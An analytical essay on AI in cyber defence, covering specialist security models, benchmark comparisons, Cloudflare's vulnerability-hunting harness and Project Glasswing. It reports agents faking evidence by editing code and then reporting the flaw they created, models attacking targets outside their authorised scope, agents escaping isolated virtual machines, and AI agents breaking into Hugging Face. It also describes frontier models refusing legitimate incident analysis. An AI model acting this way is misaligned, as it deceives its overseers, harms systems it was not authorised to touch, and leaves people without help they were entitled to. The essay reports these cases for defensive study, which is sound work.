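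On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber leads Astra by 6.1 points. Refusals might explain some of this. GPT-5.4 declined 4% of the tasks in Wang, Schiller and colleagues' runs. If Astra declined the same share, and would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, its score without refusals would be about 44.2% and the gap would be 4.3 points. Refusals could explain the whole gap only if Astra declined about 13% of the tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber is better on most security tasks even where Astra does not refuse. So domain training probably added some skill.

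Some of the gain may come from longer reasoning, as OpenAI noted that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length than Sol and uses more tokens. Its training also had drawbacks. It did worse than Sol in a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did better on ExploitBench, a harder test of exploiting V8, when agents had 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600.

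Of the three tests, the web test is closest to a defender's ordinary work. GPT-6 Cyber found about a quarter more flaws than Astra but still missed about 60% of the total. The recall figure doesn't account for false alarms.

ExploitGym scores also overstate what a model could do to well-protected software. Wang, Schiller and colleagues ran their main test without standard protections such as the random placement of programs in memory. When they switched these on and repeated the successful attacks, only 21 of GPT-5.5's 120 succeeded again, and 45 of Mythos Preview's 157.

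### Why the June scores do not fit

In June, OpenAI reported ExploitGym scores of 25.95% for GPT-5.5 and 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. These can't be compared directly with the scores in the table above. Doing so would put GPT-5.5-Cyber more than seven points ahead of its successor, which did better when OpenAI tested both models in August.

The test conditions for ExploitGym changed at least twice. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published on 9 July, reports a score of only 15.1% for GPT-5.5, although the model was the same. In August, OpenAI moved ExploitGym to a new internal version, run in isolated environments with strict monitoring.

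OpenAI's June announcement gave no time limit, so the models may have had longer then. In July, Sol scored 24.9% with two hours per task and 33.7% with six. But the same proportional improvement would lift GPT-5.5 from 15.1% to only about 20%. OpenAI may also have counted successes more generously in June. In Wang, Schiller and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.5 broke in 210 times, or 23.4% of the total, but in 90 of those it used a different flaw from the one it had been given. Looser counting on ExploitGym can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 also dropped from 63.1% to 45.8% on another test, SEC-bench Pro. More time or computing power in June probably explains part of both drops.

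Scores from the same month are safer to compare. In June, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored about 52% higher than its base model, while GPT-6 Cyber scores about 14% higher than Astra. Domain training may add less to stronger general models. But refusals by GPT-5.5 could have inflated the June difference, and two comparisons are too few to establish a trend.

### Firefox and Linux

OpenAI also tried GPT-6 Cyber on software that people depend on. It found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. It also showed that 30 known flaws were more serious than people had thought. Brian Grinstead, a Firefox engineer, said the browser's developers had already used several generations of frontier models to harden it.

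In the Linux kernel, the model reproduced 1,724 flaws and wrote working exploits for 948, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same testing system. According to C5N's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6 Cyber, una inteligencia artificial capaz de hallar fallas críticas*, 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that the Linux work cost \$1.2 million, or roughly \$1,300 per exploit. It also repeats a claim that all the flaws had been patched, but ETV Bharat reports that some fixes were still in progress.

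These findings don't measure the value of specialisation. The increase from 166 to 948 reflects both the general improvement from Sol to Astra and the added security training. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to run Astra on the same kernel with the same budget. The Firefox result has the same problem, since a newer general model might also have found flaws that its predecessors missed.

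### Cloudflare's fifty hunters

Cloudflare specialised a general model without training it. It received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders, and tried it on more than fifty of its own code repositories. According to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a single coding agent did this job badly. In a program of 100,000 lines, it might usefully cover a tenth of a percent before its working memory filled up.

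Cloudflare therefore divided the work among agents. One first maps the code and lists places where an attacker might get in. About fifty "hunters" then work in parallel, each looking for one type of attack in one part of the code. They can compile and run small programs to test possible flaws. A separate agent tries to disprove each finding and can't submit findings of its own. Other agents send hunters back to neglected areas, merge duplicates, and check whether an outsider could reach the flaw.

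The checks are needed because agents sometimes produce false evidence. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes agents that edited a program so that their exploit would work, then reported the flaw they had created. The harness now accepts a finding only if it comes with a test that runs on the original code. A conventional program confirms that the files exist, and a different AI model from the one that searched for the flaw judges the result.

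Cloudflare concludes that the harness will outlast any particular model, and R&D World reports that Mozilla reached a similar view. That seems right for a company that doesn't train frontier models, since it can swap in a better model whenever one appears. The size of the benefit is harder to judge. Cloudflare estimates that one run finds only about half of what several runs find, but it doesn't claim a recall figure because nobody knows how many flaws its code contains. Dahiya and colleagues' experiment gives a better idea of the benefit. A tester's methodology more than doubled the number of flaws that Claude Code found with the same tools.

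The model inside the harness still matters. When Cloudflare ran other frontier models in the same harness, they found many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. But Mythos Preview could combine minor flaws into a serious attack, while the other models usually stopped before doing so. An attacker who has the source code could build a similar harness, so attackers can specialise in this way too.

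### How long a specialist's lead lasts

Suppose domain training puts a specialist $g$ points above its base model, and general models improve by $v$ points a month on the same test. If progress is steady, general models catch up after

$$L = \frac{g}{v}$$

months, counted from the base model's release.

For GPT-6 Cyber on ExploitGym, $g$ is 6.1 points. We can estimate $v$ from the two latest Cyber models, whose scores rose from 32.1% to 48.5% in the 87 days between their launches, or about 5.7 points a month. If domain training added about the same amount each time, general progress accounts for this rise, and $L$ is about 1.1 months. Progress looks slower in OpenAI's July figures, where GPT-5.5 and Sol, released two to three months apart, differed by 9.8 points with a two-hour limit. At that rate, $L$ is between 1.2 and 1.9 months. The estimate also assumes that a point is equally hard to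 gain anywhere on the scale, but using log-odds instead of percentages still gives about one month for the Cyber models.

A specialist takes time to build, so some of its lead disappears before anyone can use it. GPT-6 Cyber came out 63 days after Astra. If general models improved steadily, a new one would already have matched it by then. But developers release improvements in jumps, so a specialist can stay ahead until the next large release.

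OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August and, 24 days later, began releasing Astra, a general model that scored more than ten points higher on ExploitGym. OpenAI may have had the better model before GPT-5.6-Cyber launched. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level, whereas it rated GPT-5.6-Cyber one level lower, at High. Similarly, Sol came out 17 days after the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber and did better in OpenAI's test of finding and reporting flaws.

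A specialist's lead in what it is allowed to do can last longer. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful security requests more reliably and at first limited its advanced security functions to a chosen group of testers. So for about two months, a Daybreak Red customer who wanted to develop exploits may have had to use a less skilled model because the more skilled one refused.

The defender's lead depends on which model the attacker uses. According to AISI's measurements, the best open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Early access to a frontier model therefore gives the defender a lead of four to seven months over an attacker with an open model, and domain training adds at most a month or two. If the attacker can use the latest general model without its safeguards, the specialist's only lead is what domain training adds. For most defenders, prompt access to each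 new general model should matter more than a security version of the previous one.

### Blind spots and dual use

A specialist built on a frontier model keeps its base model's blind spots as well as its abilities. In Wang, Schiller and colleagues' main test, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, with only 91 in common. A defender who had used GPT-5.5 to decide which of these flaws were dangerous would have missed 66 that an attacker with Mythos Preview could exploit. Each model had only one attempt per flaw, so some of the difference is luck, but running several models is still a sensible precaution.

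If the attacker and defender share a base model, the attacker can practise on a copy. But if both search the same code with that model and the defender searches first, it can find and fix most of the flaws the attacker would find. The defender is more exposed to attackers whose models find different flaws.

The specialist is also very good at attacking. A working exploit helps a defender decide what to patch first, but it would help an attacker just as much. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and restricts it to approved customers, with identity checks and monitoring. Using the specialist for defence requires these controls, and an attacker who stole an approved account could gain both the model's skill and permission to use it.

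### Keeping the specialist within bounds

A security agent must attack only the systems its owner has authorised. General ability makes this harder, because capable models look for ways around obstacles. In 69 of its 226 successful break-ins on ExploitGym, Mythos Preview used a flaw other than the one it was assigned. In a few cases, agents abandoned the assigned flaw as useless and searched for new ones. This behaviour may be useful inside a defender's own test network, but it could be disastrous on a customer's servers.

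OpenAI tests this by placing a vulnerable service outside the approved area. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber left the service alone in 94.49% of tests and GPT-6 Cyber in 99.93%. With them, GPT-6 Cyber left it alone every time. In a thousand runs without those instructions, the older model would attack the service about 55 times and the newer one less than once on average. If runs are independent, the newer model would still have about a 50% chance of attacking it at least once.

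Performance in this test may not carry over to other situations. GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into an online code repository, so it may have learned to behave well in similar tests. Astra's record is another reason for caution. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI found Astra going beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol, but that independent findings were less favourable.

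A defender also cannot rely on a test environment to contain the model. In controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined flaws to escape from isolated virtual machines and run code on the computers hosting them. OpenAI used the results to repair its systems, and it advises customers to isolate the model, review its actions and have people oversee risky work.

### Is this still Drexler's narrow service?

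GPT-6 Cyber serves one field, but it is much less confined than Drexler's translation system, which only turned one text into another. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* documentation lists web search, a command line, computer control and image generation among the previous Cyber model's tools. OpenAI stressed that GPT-5.5-Cyber had kept the general intelligence of GPT-5.5. Training made these models better at security work and less likely to refuse it, but it did not remove their other abilities.

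Developers also have little time for the long testing that Drexler saw as an advantage of services. OpenAI released three full Cyber models between 22 June and 5 November. A developer that spent six months testing such a model would probably release a specialist weaker than the general models available by then.

Cloudflare's harness is closer to Drexler's idea. Each hunter looks for one type of attack, a validator can only challenge findings, and a person must approve every patch. The harness takes in code and produces reports and proposed repairs. But the model inside each part is still general. Hunters can start further hunters when they notice something outside their own task, and these account for about 9% of all tasks. Hunters can also fake a result if nothing stops them. Drexler's service was safe partly because translation gave it so little to act on. Cloudflare has to get the same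 protection from the software around the model, which must withstand an agent whose main skill is finding flaws in software.

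## How much is a defender's knowledge of its own systems worth?

Even if a company and an intruder run the same frontier model, the company can give its copy a good deal of information that the intruder's copy lacks, including source code, logs and the changes its engineers plan to make next week. Under the definition of outmatching, the value of this knowledge is how much it reduces the attacker's chance of success, $p$, or the cost of keeping $p$ low.

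### What an owner can know

With source code, a model can trace untrusted input through every branch of a program, including branches that an outsider might fail to trigger in months of trying. The owner can also test many suspected flaws on a copy with extra checks switched on, where they either cause a crash or turn out to be harmless.

A map of the network shows which machines hold something valuable and which connections lead to them. The defender can then watch most closely the few connections that every intruder has to use.

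Logs record what normal use looks like. If an accountant who opens about ten files a day opens ten thousand one night, only someone with a record of ordinary days can tell that anything is wrong. Logs also keep the early steps of an intrusion, which may look harmless until they are seen alongside later ones. A calendar of planned changes removes false alarms, since a new administrator account is much less suspicious if the IT department scheduled it for that morning. The owner can also time changes, such as replacing passwords or rebuilding servers, to make what an intruder has learned out of date.

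Finally, the owner knows where its decoys are. Suppose 5 of a network's 100 machines are decoys. An intruder who tries 10 machines at random has about a 42% chance of touching at least one. Employees have no reason to open a decoy, so an alert from one is rarely false. This works only while the intruder can't tell a decoy from a real machine.

### What intruders find out

Owners often know less about their own networks than they could. In January 2016 the head of the US National Security Agency's hacking division gave a public talk on how to defend against state hackers (Joyce (2016), *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*). According to Fortune (2016), he attributed his team's success to "knowing that network better than the people who set it up". He also denied that state hackers mainly rely on unknown software flaws. His main advice, as The Register (2016) reports it, was to know every device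 and technology on the network. An intruder studies what is actually running, which can differ from what the network's designers intended. It may include a forgotten test server or the account of somebody who left two years ago.

AI can help owners catch up. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol to check his very simple personal website. In about 15 minutes it listed 13 problems, such as an insecure software library and a missing setting whose absence would have let others forge email from his address. Many were probably harmless on their own. A stranger with the same model could have spotted some of them from outside, but only an agent with access to Brockman's accounts could repair them. The repairs took about an hour.

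The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can replace a stolen key far more easily than a stolen design. The same reasoning applies to a company's private knowledge. After a leak, the company can move its decoys and change its passwords, and it will keep generating new logs. But a thief who copies the source code can study it for years, so a defence that works only while the code stays secret is fragile. Secrecy still has some value, because stealing the code takes time and may set off an alarm.

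For open-source software, attackers have the code from the start and can practise on a private copy for as long as they like. The defender still knows which version it runs, how the software is configured and what normal traffic looks like.

### How much does inside information help a model?

The cleanest way to measure the value of this knowledge would be to test one model twice on the same applications with the same budget, once with the source code and once without. GPT-6 Cyber's 40.3% recall on web applications covers only the case without source code.

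There is better evidence on the value of having a description of the flaw. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on fifteen known flaws. It exploited 87% of them when given their public descriptions and 7% without them. GPT-4 is now very old, and a description of the flaw is a much bigger hint than source code. Owners also don't have descriptions of flaws they haven't discovered. They do have old bug reports, security tickets and design documents, which may narrow the search. Brockman recommends giving these to a defensive agent along with the code, but he doesn't measure how much they help.

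### Project Glasswing

Much more evidence exists on what happens when owners search their own code with a strong model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to twelve launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Anthropic itself, for defensive work. IBM joined in May. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these 13 firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. He counted the flaws that became public in each firm's products every month from October 2025 to September 2026, and estimated

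$$\log(1+N_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\,G_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

$N_{it}$ is the number of flaws for firm $i$ in month $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for lasting differences between firms, $\delta_t$ accounts for whatever affects all firms in a given month, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is random variation. $G_{it}$ is 1 once a firm has access to the model and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ measures the extra growth at firms with access. Mosk's estimate of $\beta$ is 0.784, and since $e^{0.784} \approx 2.2$, disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. High-impact flaws rose by about 150%.

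This reading assumes that, without Glasswing, both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate. Mosk found no significant divergence in the months before the partners had access, and no effect when he tested a false launch date a year earlier. He also looked for signs that China had begun withholding flaws, but Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after April. The size of the effect still depends a good deal on the comparison used.

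| Comparison | Estimated rise in disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | 120% |
| The 27 Chinese technology firms identified by name | 90% |
| All 267 Chinese firms, with the effect of Claude Opus 4.6 separated out | 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | 40% |

The third row matters because Chinese firms also lacked Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. The headline figure therefore partly measures access to that model. The last row covers only the two months after the launch and is statistically weaker. It may also be too low, because Anthropic gave early access to more than 40 organisations it didn't name, and some of the 26 comparison firms may be among them. Oracle, one of those firms, went from 28 published flaws a month to 67 in April and May, and Anthropic said in its May update on Glasswing that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster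 than before.

Firms' searches of their own code also can't explain the whole 120%, because flaws found by their own staff account for only about a third of the total rise. The average Glasswing firm published about 4 of these a month before the launch and 32 afterwards. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, although independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview. Some of the outsiders may have worked for Anthropic or another partner, and others could use public models.

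The firms also had their source code all along, so Mosk's study measures what a stronger model adds to an owner's knowledge, but not what that knowledge is worth. Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects gives a little evidence on this, because Anthropic was an outsider to most of them. By late May the scan had produced 23,019 candidate flaws. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those the model rated as serious and judged 90.6% to be genuine. A strong model with access to the code can evidently find many flaws in other people's software.

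Owners have a clearer advantage in making repairs. Companies using Anthropic's public scanning tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, whereas open-source projects had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to the companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

### Did attackers lose anything?

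Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Afterwards, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the large non-Chinese firms, so the fall in the share may not reflect a large defensive gain.

Suppose firms publish 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them. If the firms then publish 2,200 and attackers still exploit 14, the share drops from 1.4% to 0.64% with no attacks prevented. Mosk attributes the fall to this kind of dilution and calls it "suggestive rather than established". Against Chinese firms, the fall is statistically significant within one month of publication but not within three. Against the large non-Chinese firms, it is significant within three months but not within one.

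Most of the fall came from *zero-days*, flaws that became public after attackers had started using them. Companies often discover a zero-day because they notice an attack, whereas a flaw that a model finds by reading code has usually harmed nobody yet. Adding many such flaws to the total lowers the share of zero-days almost automatically. If the model were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days should eventually fall too. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so six months is too short to tell whether this is happening.

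The study gives some reassurance about the risk of publishing so many flaws. Attackers did not visibly take advantage of the extra disclosures, although exploit code became public for about two thirds more of the Glasswing firms' flaws. But the exploited cases are so few that Mosk can rule out only a doubling of attacks, not a smaller increase. Attackers also did not have Mythos Preview, so the result may not hold once they have something comparable.

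### Finding has outrun fixing

Mosk found no slowdown in repairs. For flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers, the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% at the Glasswing firms relative to other vendors. The security teams of Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, still had a median repair time of one day. But both measures cover only flaws that had already become public. A firm could also keep up with outside reports, which often come with a deadline, while building up a private backlog of flaws found by its own model.

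The public records of Anthropic's open-source work show a backlog of unfixed flaws. DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. By 2 November Anthropic had 37,966 candidate flaws, of which 7,349 appeared in its public ledger and 217 were marked there as fixed. Over the previous eight weeks the number of candidates had grown by 11,813 and the number of fixes by 15. Anthropic's own dashboard lists more fixes, 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported to projects, but that is still only 12%. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic withheld the details others would need to check an earlier set of figures. Anthropic says that publishing unpatched flaws would put users at risk.

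Not every candidate flaw is worth fixing. In an earlier check, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the severity ratings that Claude and the software's maintainers gave the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Doubtful reports also take time from people who could be repairing real flaws, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

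Mythos Preview's first search of curl produced five reports. Curl's maintainers confirmed one as a low-severity flaw and judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug. Anthropic later sent 45 more reports, and by 9 November the project had settled 25 of them, rejecting 19 and confirming 6 as low severity. But Stenberg also credited Anthropic with a significant flaw that curl fixed in October, and AISLE had found six flaws in August. Mythos Preview's first search had therefore missed flaws in curl, so its low-severity result reflects the limits of the search as much as the safety of the code.

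Even a finished patch protects only those who install it. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told IT Brew (*Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*) that patching is especially hard for operators of critical infrastructure, and that it is unclear how much organisations with fewer resources will benefit. According to R&D World, Cloudflare's Bourzikas warned that companies that patch faster than they can test will introduce worse bugs than they remove.

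### A toy model of the race for flaws

A simple model shows how these pieces fit together. Its numbers are invented. Suppose a program has $N$ flaws, the defender fixes each with probability $f$, and the attacker finds each with probability $a$, all independently. The attacker has an opening if it finds at least one flaw that the defender hasn't fixed, which happens with probability

$$P = 1 - \bigl(1-(1-f)\,a\bigr)^N.$$

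If a system has 100 flaws and an attacker finds 10% of them, a defender who fixes 95% of the flaws still leaves an opening about 39% of the time. Fixing 99% reduces this to about 10%. If an attack needs two separate flaws, as many do, fixing 95% leaves an opening only about 9% of the time.

Slow repairs reduce $f$, the share of flaws that the defender finds and repairs, and whose repairs users install, in time. If the defender finds 99% of flaws and repairs 80% of those, and users install 90% of the repairs, $f$ is only about 71% and $P$ is about 95%. Finding every flaw would lower $P$ by less than half a percentage point, so a better flaw-finding model would add almost nothing for this defender until repairs speed up.

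The assumption of independence matters even more. Some flaws are easier for everyone to find, so an attacker should do worse than usual on the flaws a defender has missed. The table keeps the attacker's overall success rate at 10% and varies only the attacker's chance of finding a flaw the defender hasn't fixed.

| Attacker's chance of finding an unfixed flaw | Opening if the defender fixes 95% | Opening if the defender fixes 99% |
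|---|---|---|
| 2% (the two sides find similar flaws) | 10% | 2% |
| 10% (no relation) | 39% | 10% |
| 50% (the attacker finds what the defender misses) | 92% | 39% |

The ExploitGym results from the previous section give a rough idea of the real overlap, although they concern exploiting known flaws, not finding new ones. GPT-5.5 exploited about 13% of all the flaws, but only about 4% of those that Mythos Preview had failed to exploit. If the defender had used Mythos Preview and fixed everything it could exploit, an attacker with GPT-5.5 would have succeeded on the remaining flaws about a third as often as on the full set. With the models swapped, the attacker's success rate would have fallen by only about half, from 17% to 8%.

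Other evidence also suggests overlap. About 1,650 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger were duplicates, and maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Mosk also found that outside researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch. This would be expected if the firms' own teams were finding the same flaws, but part of the decline may have begun before the launch.

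Private knowledge is less valuable when the flaws it reveals overlap little with those attackers can find. If source code reveals a flaw that no outsider could find or reach, fixing it hardly changes $P$. A defender gains most by fixing the flaws that attackers are likely to find, so it should also search its systems as an outsider would.

### What happens when both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how such contests change as both sides invest more. They write the attacker's expected success as a function $F(A,D)$ of the attacker's investment $A$ and the defender's investment $D$. To measure how easy attack is, they take the smallest $A$ that gives the attacker some chosen level of success $S^*$, and divide $D$ by it:

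$$R_{S^*}(D) = \frac{D}{\min\{A : F(A,D)=S^*\}}.$$

If an attacker must spend \$2 million to reach that level against a defence costing \$1 million, $R$ is 0.5. A larger $R$ means attack is easier.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of invasions and of software attacks follow the same pattern. When investment is low, spending more helps the attacker, who finds gaps the defender hasn't covered, but at high levels it helps the defender, who eventually covers nearly everything. They compare this to a wall along a border. A complete wall is much more than twice as useful as one that covers half the border, because an army can walk round the half wall.

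The toy model behaves the same way. Suppose each side independently finds each of the 100 flaws with probability $u$, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw the defender missed is then $1-(1-u(1-u))^{100}$.

| Chance that each side finds any given flaw | Chance of an opening |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
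| 99.9% | 10% |

Better models for everyone could therefore weaken security for a long time before they improve it. Private knowledge can shorten this period if it keeps the defender well ahead. If the attacker finds 90% of flaws and the defender finds 99.9%, the chance of an opening is about 9%, compared with near certainty if both find 90%. But few defenders are likely to have found close to 99.9% of the flaws in their programs. Even curl was still yielding new flaws in October. Developers also keep introducing flaws as they add code.

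### How Hugging Face noticed an intruder

Since some flaws will remain, a defender also needs to notice when somebody exploits one. In July 2026 a group of AI agents, later traced to OpenAI, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company already used language models to pick out important signals in its security records. Several of these signals, taken together, revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and establish what the intruders had done, which credentials they had touched and which of their actions were decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

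Only Hugging Face had these records, and they clearly helped. But the intruders had already collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes, any day of the week, which suggests its response had been too slow. The company doesn't give a false-positive rate, so it is unclear how many false alarms staff would have to handle with such a detector.

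A defender's private records are useful only if it has a model that will read them and that it can trust with them. Hugging Face did the later analysis with the open model GLM-5.2 because the commercial frontier models it tried first refused. The logs were full of real attack commands, and those models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Because Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, the stolen credentials in the logs also stayed inside the company.

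## When do small, fast and cheap models make the better defence?

Hugging Face used its agents to analyse about 17,000 events from a break-in it already knew about. A defender looking for an unknown attack has far more to read. A large company's systems might record a billion logins, file openings, emails and network connections in a day, any of which could be part of an intrusion. The defender has to check them all, at least briefly, while the attacker can work on one account or server and ignore nearly everything else.

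The attacker can therefore spend far more on each decision. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on AISI's hardest cyber range cost \$168. A defender who spread \$168 over a billion events could afford to read only about eight tokens of each, even at the lowest price in the table below. When screening events at this volume, the cost and speed of each check can matter more than a model's peak ability.

### The cost of reading everything

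Suppose it takes 500 tokens to describe each event and its context, such as the account's recent activity. A billion events a day would then take 500 billion tokens.

| Model that reads every event | Price per million input tokens | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | \$12.50 | \$6.25 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | \$2.00 | \$1 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | \$0.10 | \$50,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | \$0.02 | \$10,000 |

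A specialist model is cheap only if it is also small, since the Cyber model costs about three times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it came from. OpenAI's price list covers Luna and the Cyber model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives the price of GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released on 17 November. The price of Llama comes from Future AGI's *DeepInfra models & pricing*, an undated list of models that the company DeepInfra hosts.

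These figures cover reading only. GPT-6.2 Sol charges \$10 per million output tokens, so a ten-token answer to each event would add \$100,000 a day, and 500 tokens of reasoning per event would add \$5 million. If 400 of the 500 tokens read for each event are the same instructions every time, GPT-6 Sol's discount for repeated input cuts its daily reading cost from \$1 million to \$280,000.

Prices also change quickly. OpenAI's small Luna models fell from \$1 per million input tokens in June to \$0.10 in September, while its larger Sol models fell from \$5 to \$2 (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Sol therefore went from 5 times the price of Luna to 20 times. But even as token prices fall, the cost of completing a task has been rising and companies find it hard to predict, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI slashes prices for Luna and Terra AI models*.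 A detector that reads a fixed amount of input and gives a one-word answer avoids most of this uncertainty.

### Deadlines

Some checks are useful only if they finish in time. A customer paying by card has to wait at the till for the bank's answer, and a firewall has to hold traffic back while it checks whether to block it.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SecJev*, measured how quickly small security models can decide. SecJev is a family of four models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. Each reads an observation, a question and a list of possible answers in a single pass. It gives every answer $k$ a score $z_k$, and converts the scores into probabilities:

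$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The constant $T$ makes the probabilities more or less extreme without changing which answer is most likely. The model writes no text, which saves time. The researchers ran it on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card from 2020.

| Model | Median time, up to 512 tokens | Median time, 2,048 to 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SecJev-0.8B | 79 ms | 164 ms |
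| SecJev-4B | 109 ms | 579 ms |

Suppose a bank's model has 100 milliseconds to judge a payment. On this hardware, the smaller model would usually meet that deadline for a short input. The larger model is about four points more accurate but would usually miss the deadline for the same input. Newer hardware would make both faster. Fraud detectors that score rows of figures instead of text are much faster than either.

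Network traffic leaves less time for each decision. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second can deliver a full-sized packet of 1,500 bytes every 1.2 microseconds, so about 66,000 packets would arrive while SecJev-0.8B judged one. No language model can inspect each packet before letting it through. A model can instead judge a summary of a whole connection, or read a copy of the traffic and have the connection cut afterwards. A delay of a second or two may then be acceptable, since the fastest data theft that Palo Alto Networks reported took 39 seconds.

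A defender also has to decide what happens when the model misses its deadline. If a bank approves payments that have no score yet, a detector with 95% recall that times out on 5% of attacks catches only about 90%. Attackers could cause more timeouts by sending longer inputs, since SecJev-4B takes five times as long over long inputs as over short ones. Cutting inputs off at a fixed length would keep the model on time but leave the rest of each long input unchecked.

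Faster answers cost more even from the same model. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic charges \$8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, \$4 if the customer submits requests in batches, and \$16 for a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast. A defender who can wait for batch results can therefore process four times as many input tokens for the same money as one who needs the fast mode.

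### How accurate are small decision models?

Chen and colleagues tested SecJev on 14 tasks, including spotting malicious instructions in text that an agent reads, recognising attack traffic and sorting logins by a stated rule. They compared it with Kev, a family of small general decision models that they used to build three of the four SecJev models. Averaged over the tasks, SecJev-0.8B scored 90.3%, while Kev-9B, with eleven times the parameters, scored 69.8%. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 62.9%.

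That is a large gain from specialised training, but six of the tasks only require the model to apply a rule given in its input. SecJev-4B got 99.9% on these. Chen and colleagues had computed the correct answers with an ordinary program, and a defender with the same structured records could do the same at almost no cost. SecJev-4B scored 85% on five tasks that require identifying the kind of source the data came from, such as an attack or normal use. Some of those questions may have no reliable answer. Two people reviewed 100 of them and agreed that the evidence was sufficient in only 28.

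The decision design itself added little. An ordinary language model of the same size, with the same security training and a one-token answer, scored within half a point of SecJev and was nearly as fast, though it used more memory. Kev's general decision training did help, as the 0.8-billion-parameter model scored 2.2 points lower when it skipped that step and went straight to security training.

SecJev did worse on data from new sources. With four worked examples in each prompt, the 4-billion-parameter model found 94.6% of malicious connections in one dataset and 99.8% of hidden instructions in another, but it also flagged 14.2% and 32.6% of the harmless cases, respectively. Half the cases in each test were attacks. If instead only one connection in a thousand were malicious, about 0.7% of the model's traffic alerts would be genuine. The comparison includes no frontier model, and the researchers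 did not test whether SecJev stops attacks in a working network.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

False alarms matter less if another model checks them. In a *cascade*, a cheap model screens everything and passes on what it flags to a costlier one. With $n$ events, a cost per event of $c_1$ for the first model and $c_2$ for the second, and a share $e$ of events passed on, the total cost is

$$C = n\,(c_1 + e\,c_2).$$

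If Llama 3.1 8B screens the billion events for \$10,000 and passes 0.1% of them to GPT-6.2 Sol, the second stage adds \$1,000, for a total of \$11,000 a day. Reading every event with Sol would cost \$1 million. If Sol writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning about each event it receives, the second stage adds \$21,000 instead of \$1,000, but using both models is still far cheaper.

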